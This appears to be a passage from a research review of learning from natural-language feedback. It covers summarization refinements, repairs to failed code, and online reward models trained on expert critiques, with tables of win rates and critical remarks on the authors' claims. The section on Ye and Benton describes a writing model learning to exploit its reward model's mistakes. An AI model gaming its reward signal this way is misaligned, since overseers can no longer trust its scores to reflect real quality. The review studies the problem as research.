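In 2023, the reference summaries were the annotators' ideal summaries instead of the Reddit users' own. Judges preferred the annotators' summaries 72.0 ± 3.2% of the time, so a model of the same quality would get a lower win rate than in 2022.

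### What failed with 100 comments

GPT-3 fine-tuned on 100 refinements had a win rate of 19.6 ± 1.5% against the new references, and GPT-3 fine-tuned on 100 initial summaries, without any comments, also scored 19.6%. InstructGPT scored 22.5 ± 1.6%. In the 2022 paper, both fine-tuned models had beaten InstructGPT, and the one trained on refinements had come first.

The authors mainly suspect that the comments explain the difference in results. They wrote the 2022 comments themselves and often described what the better summary should contain, whereas the hired annotators' comments were more varied. The other possible causes they list are stronger references, independent judges, a larger test, and changes to the prompts, the training settings and the rule for choosing refinements.

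Stronger references explain why all the scores fell, but not why the order changed. The comments can't fully explain the new order either, because fine-tuning on initial summaries doesn't use them and still fell from nine points above InstructGPT to three points below. The training settings may have contributed, since GPT-3 went through the 100 examples four times in 2022 and only once in 2023. Chance may also have contributed, because the 2022 test had only 100 posts. The 2023 result deserves more weight because its standard errors were about a third as large.

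The 2022 rule for choosing refinements also failed. To test it, the authors had InstructGPT write five refinements for each of 200 posts, and human evaluators ranked them. The table shows how often each rule's choice beat a refinement picked at random:

| Rule for choosing a refinement | Win rate over a random choice |
|---|---|
| Most similar embedding to the comment (the 2022 rule) | 48.3 ± 3.0% |
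| InstructGPT's judgement of whether it follows the comment | 56.0 ± 3.0% |
| Reward model trained on 5,000 comparisons | 63.3 ± 2.7% |
| Longest refinement | 65.0 ± 2.7% |

For the rest of the study, the authors used InstructGPT to choose the refinements. They asked it in five wordings whether each refinement followed the comment, and averaged the probabilities it gave to a positive answer. Averaging helped because the scores varied with the wording, from 50.0% to 58.0%.

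Picking the longest refinement did at least as well as anything else, even though it requires no understanding of the post or the comment. This makes some sense because most comments asked for missing information, and the initial summaries averaged 29 tokens, compared with 41 for the annotators' ideal summaries. But the judges may also have been partly rewarding length itself. The authors considered length a shortcut specific to summarization and did not use it to choose their training data.

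### What held with 5,000 comments

With the full training set, the method came first among the fine-tuned models:

| Model | Win rate against the new references |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on refinements (the method) | 31.3 ± 1.7% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on annotators' ideal summaries | 28.9 ± 1.7% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on initial summaries | 27.3 ± 1.7% |
| InstructGPT | 22.5 ± 1.6% |

The method leads fine-tuning on initial summaries by four points, or about 1.7 standard errors, treating the two results as independent. It leads fine-tuning on human summaries by only one standard error. The abstract's claim that the method outperforms training on human summaries is therefore too strong, though the results suggest that it is about as good.

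Even a tie is surprising, because judges preferred the human summaries to the initial ones 83.2% of the time, compared with 69.1% for the chosen refinements. Scheurer and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 learns more easily from refinements because a closely related model wrote them. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3's average loss was 1.37 on the refinements and 1.61 on the human summaries, so the refinements were easier for it to predict. Using refinements saves little labor, however, because annotators took only slightly longer to write an ideal summary than to write a comment.

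Comments still improved the refinements themselves, but by less than before. These are the win rates over the initial summary:

| Summary | Win rate over the initial summary |
|---|---|
| Refinement without comment | 59.4 ± 2.1% |
| Refinement with comment, no selection | 63.9 ± 2.0% |
| Refinement with comment, best of 5 | 69.1 ± 1.9% |

In 2022, asking InstructGPT for a better summary without giving it a comment did not help. This time it did, and the comment added only 4.5 points, about half as much as before. Giving a comment and selecting the best of five refinements together added nearly ten points, which is unlikely to be chance. But the authors did not try selecting the best of five without a comment, so some of that gain may come from having five attempts.

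Crowd workers also checked whether refinements addressed the main point of the comment. The chosen refinements did so 57.4% of the time, compared with 30.8% for refinements written without the comment. InstructGPT was using the comments, but it often missed their main point.

### Comments against comparisons

The authors could now test comments against comparisons of summaries of the same posts. They trained OPT, an open model with 13 billion parameters, as a reward model on the 5,000 comparisons. InstructGPT then wrote 64 summaries of each test post, and the reward model picked the best. A separate group of judgements gave these results:

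| Method | Win rate in the separate evaluation |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on annotators' ideal summaries | 35.4 ± 1.8% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on refinements | 36.0 ± 1.8% |
| InstructGPT, best of 64 | 45.1 ± 1.9% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on refinements, best of 64 | 50.8 ± 1.9% |

These figures should not be ranked together with the earlier ones. When people judged the same summaries from the two fine-tuned models again, alongside different competitors, the models' win rates rose by about five and seven points. Both increases are larger than the method's lead over any other fine-tuned model in the main evaluation.

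Comparisons beat comments by nine points in this test and took much less time to collect. At the annotators' average speeds, 5,000 comparisons take about 85 hours and 5,000 comments about 253. But the reward model needs 64 summaries of every new post, while the fine-tuned model writes one. The two methods also started from different models. The test shows which method worked better in 2023, but not which kind of feedback contains more useful information.

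Using both kinds of feedback worked best. The authors conclude that comments and comparisons teach a model different things. This is plausible, but they did not try best of 64 with a model fine-tuned on initial or ideal summaries, which might have improved as much. Still, the 50.8% is a better basis for calling the summaries "human-level" than the 2022 result was, because the human summaries were better and the judges were independent. That result took 5,000 comments, 5,000 comparisons and 64 attempts per post.

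Scheurer et al. also trained GPT-3 to write its own feedback on a draft and then rewrite the draft. That model scored only 26.1%.

### Repeated rounds

In principle, people can comment on the newly trained model's summaries and repeat the process, so that each round deals with the mistakes that remain. Scheurer and colleagues tried this with 100 comments per round. They compared the results with training on the same number of refinements from the first round alone:

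| Training on several rounds | Compared with | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two rounds, one after the other | First-round refinements in two batches | 53.2 ± 1.9% |
| Two rounds, one after the other | 200 first-round refinements at once | 49.4 ± 1.9% |
| Three rounds, one after the other | 300 first-round refinements at once | 50.9 ± 1.9% |
| Two rounds, pooled | 200 first-round refinements at once | 48.9 ± 1.9% |
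| Three rounds, pooled | 300 first-round refinements at once | 55.6 ± 1.9% |

Only the last result is clearly better than a tie. The authors suspect that a model trained on one round after another forgets what it learned earlier, and that pooling the data would prevent this. They could not explain why pooling helped with three rounds but not with two.

### Writing code

Programs are easier to judge than summaries because a computer can run them. Chen and colleagues tested ILF on Mostly Basic Python Problems, a collection of 974 beginner exercises, each with three automatic tests. They used CodeGen-Mono, an open model with 6.1 billion parameters. It made 30 attempts at each exercise, and on about a third of the exercises all 30 failed.

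For each of these exercises, annotators chose a failed program that looked easy to repair. They described what was wrong and how to fix it, then made the smallest correction that would pass the tests. CodeGen could rarely use these comments. Only 2.0% of its rewrites worked, compared with 0.4% when the comment was about a different program. The researchers therefore trained a second copy of CodeGen to do the rewriting, using 44 comments and corrections. This copy produced a working program for 78 of another 128 exercises, and they fine-tuned the original model on those 78 programs.

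They then tested the result on 100 other exercises:

| Training data | Success in one attempt | At least one success in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites based on human comments (ILF) | 36% | 68% |
| Human corrections | 33% | 68% |
| None | 26% | 59% |
| Rewrites based on model-written comments | 25% | 59% |
| Correct programs supplied with the exercises | 22% | 63% |

Here the method clearly beat training on ready-made solutions, which lowered the share of exercises solved in one attempt. Chen and colleagues suspect that those solutions were too unlike the code CodeGen would write, while the rewrites and human corrections stayed close to it. This resembles their explanation for the summaries. If it is right, much of the benefit comes from good examples in a style close to the model's own, and comments are one way to obtain them. Human corrections did nearly as well as the method, and the three-point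 difference on 100 exercises could easily be chance.

The tests also removed the problem of choosing a refinement. The authors could discard any program that failed, which they could not do with a mediocre summary.

The paper counts 122 comments, 44 for training the rewriting model and 78 for the successful rewrites. But annotators had to comment on all 128 exercises to get those 78 rewrites, so the total is 172. A comment and correction together cost $23 and took 27 minutes on average, which comes to about $4,000 and 77 hours in total. Developers could avoid most of the corrections by using a stronger model for the rewriting. CodeGen still reached 34% when GPT-3.5 did the rewriting and 32% when GPT-4 did, with only two worked examples in the prompt.

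Model-written comments did worse than human ones at the time. They came from text-davinci-002, a later InstructGPT model that also did the rewriting in this test. Giving the model one worked example instead of two reduced success to 19%, and letting it comment on up to 200 exercises did not close the gap. In samples of 50 comments each, people addressed an average of 1.8 bugs per comment and the model 1.1. Every program had failed its tests, but about 14% of the model's comments listed nothing to fix, including one that read "Great job!" Chen and colleagues expected the gap to narrow as models improved.

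### Was the method more efficient?

In 2022, Perez contrasted the method's 100 comments with the roughly 64,000 labels that OpenAI had collected for its earlier work. That comparison left out the human feedback that OpenAI had already used to train InstructGPT, the model that wrote the refinements. The 2023 experiment found no benefit from 100 comments.

The number of labels is a poor measure of efficiency. Scheurer and colleagues tested OpenAI's released reward model, trained on about 64,000 comparisons, on their own annotators' choices, and it predicted 63.8% of them correctly. A reward model of the same size trained on 5,000 comparisons from their own data reached 69.6%. The two models used different training losses, but the result suggests that a small set of labels can be more useful than a large one if it matches the task better.

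The authors' claims became more modest over time. In 2023 they acknowledged that they had not demonstrated higher sample efficiency. Chen and colleagues claim higher sample efficiency only over training on demonstrations (examples of good outputs). The code experiment supports this claim, since the method did better with the same number of exercises, but the summarization experiment gives it little support.

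### Training a reward model on comments

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) measured savings directly, but it used comments to train a reward model rather than to produce rewrites for fine-tuning.

They trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to write short stories of about 1,000 words. A much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, played the part of a human expert, writing a detailed critique of each story and scoring it out of 100. The procedure was as follows:

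1. The expert critiques and scores stories by the untrained model, and a copy of Qwen3-8B learns to reproduce these judgements. This copy becomes the reward model.
2. Reinforcement learning trains the writing model to score highly under the reward model.
3. After several hundred training steps, the expert critiques a fresh set of stories. The reward model learns from these critiques, and the reinforcement learning continues.

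The writing model gradually learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes, so the reward model needs fresh critiques of the latest stories to correct them. "Online" in the title refers to collecting feedback in this way.

As a yardstick, Ye and Benton had the expert score every story during training, which raised the average score by 39 points. They then calculated what share of that gain the cheaper procedure achieved:

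share recovered = (score with the procedure − starting score) / (score with full expert grading − starting score)

The procedure recovered about 80% of the gain with up to 20 times fewer expert judgements, and the whole gain with three times fewer. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to write plans for AI safety experiments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The procedure recovered the whole gain in that test with ten times fewer judgements.

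The written critiques seem to have mattered. When Ye and Benton trained a reward model for the stories on the expert's scores alone, the writing model began to exploit it within 200 steps of every update. A reward model trained on the critiques alone did as well as one trained on both. This is some of the most direct evidence that models learn more from comments than from ratings alone. But the scores-only model also scored each story immediately, while the others reasoned about it first, which may explain part of the difference.

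The savings are measured against an expert who grades everything, not against the same number of comparisons. By the paper's ratios, full grading took roughly 150,000 judgements of stories, so 20 times fewer is still about 7,500. Training the reward model on only a few critiques initially made it agree less with the expert. Ye and Benton also tried putting guidance into the reward model's prompt instead of retraining it. For the stories, a grading guide based on the critiques needed about 3,000 judgements and example critiques needed about 5,000, but neither recovered more than about 35% of the gain. For the research plans, this approach was no better than an unaided reward model, which recovered 39%.

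Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, on two tasks, with feedback from Claude instead of people. A human expert would probably be less consistent than Claude, and would need far longer to write several thousand detailed critiques.
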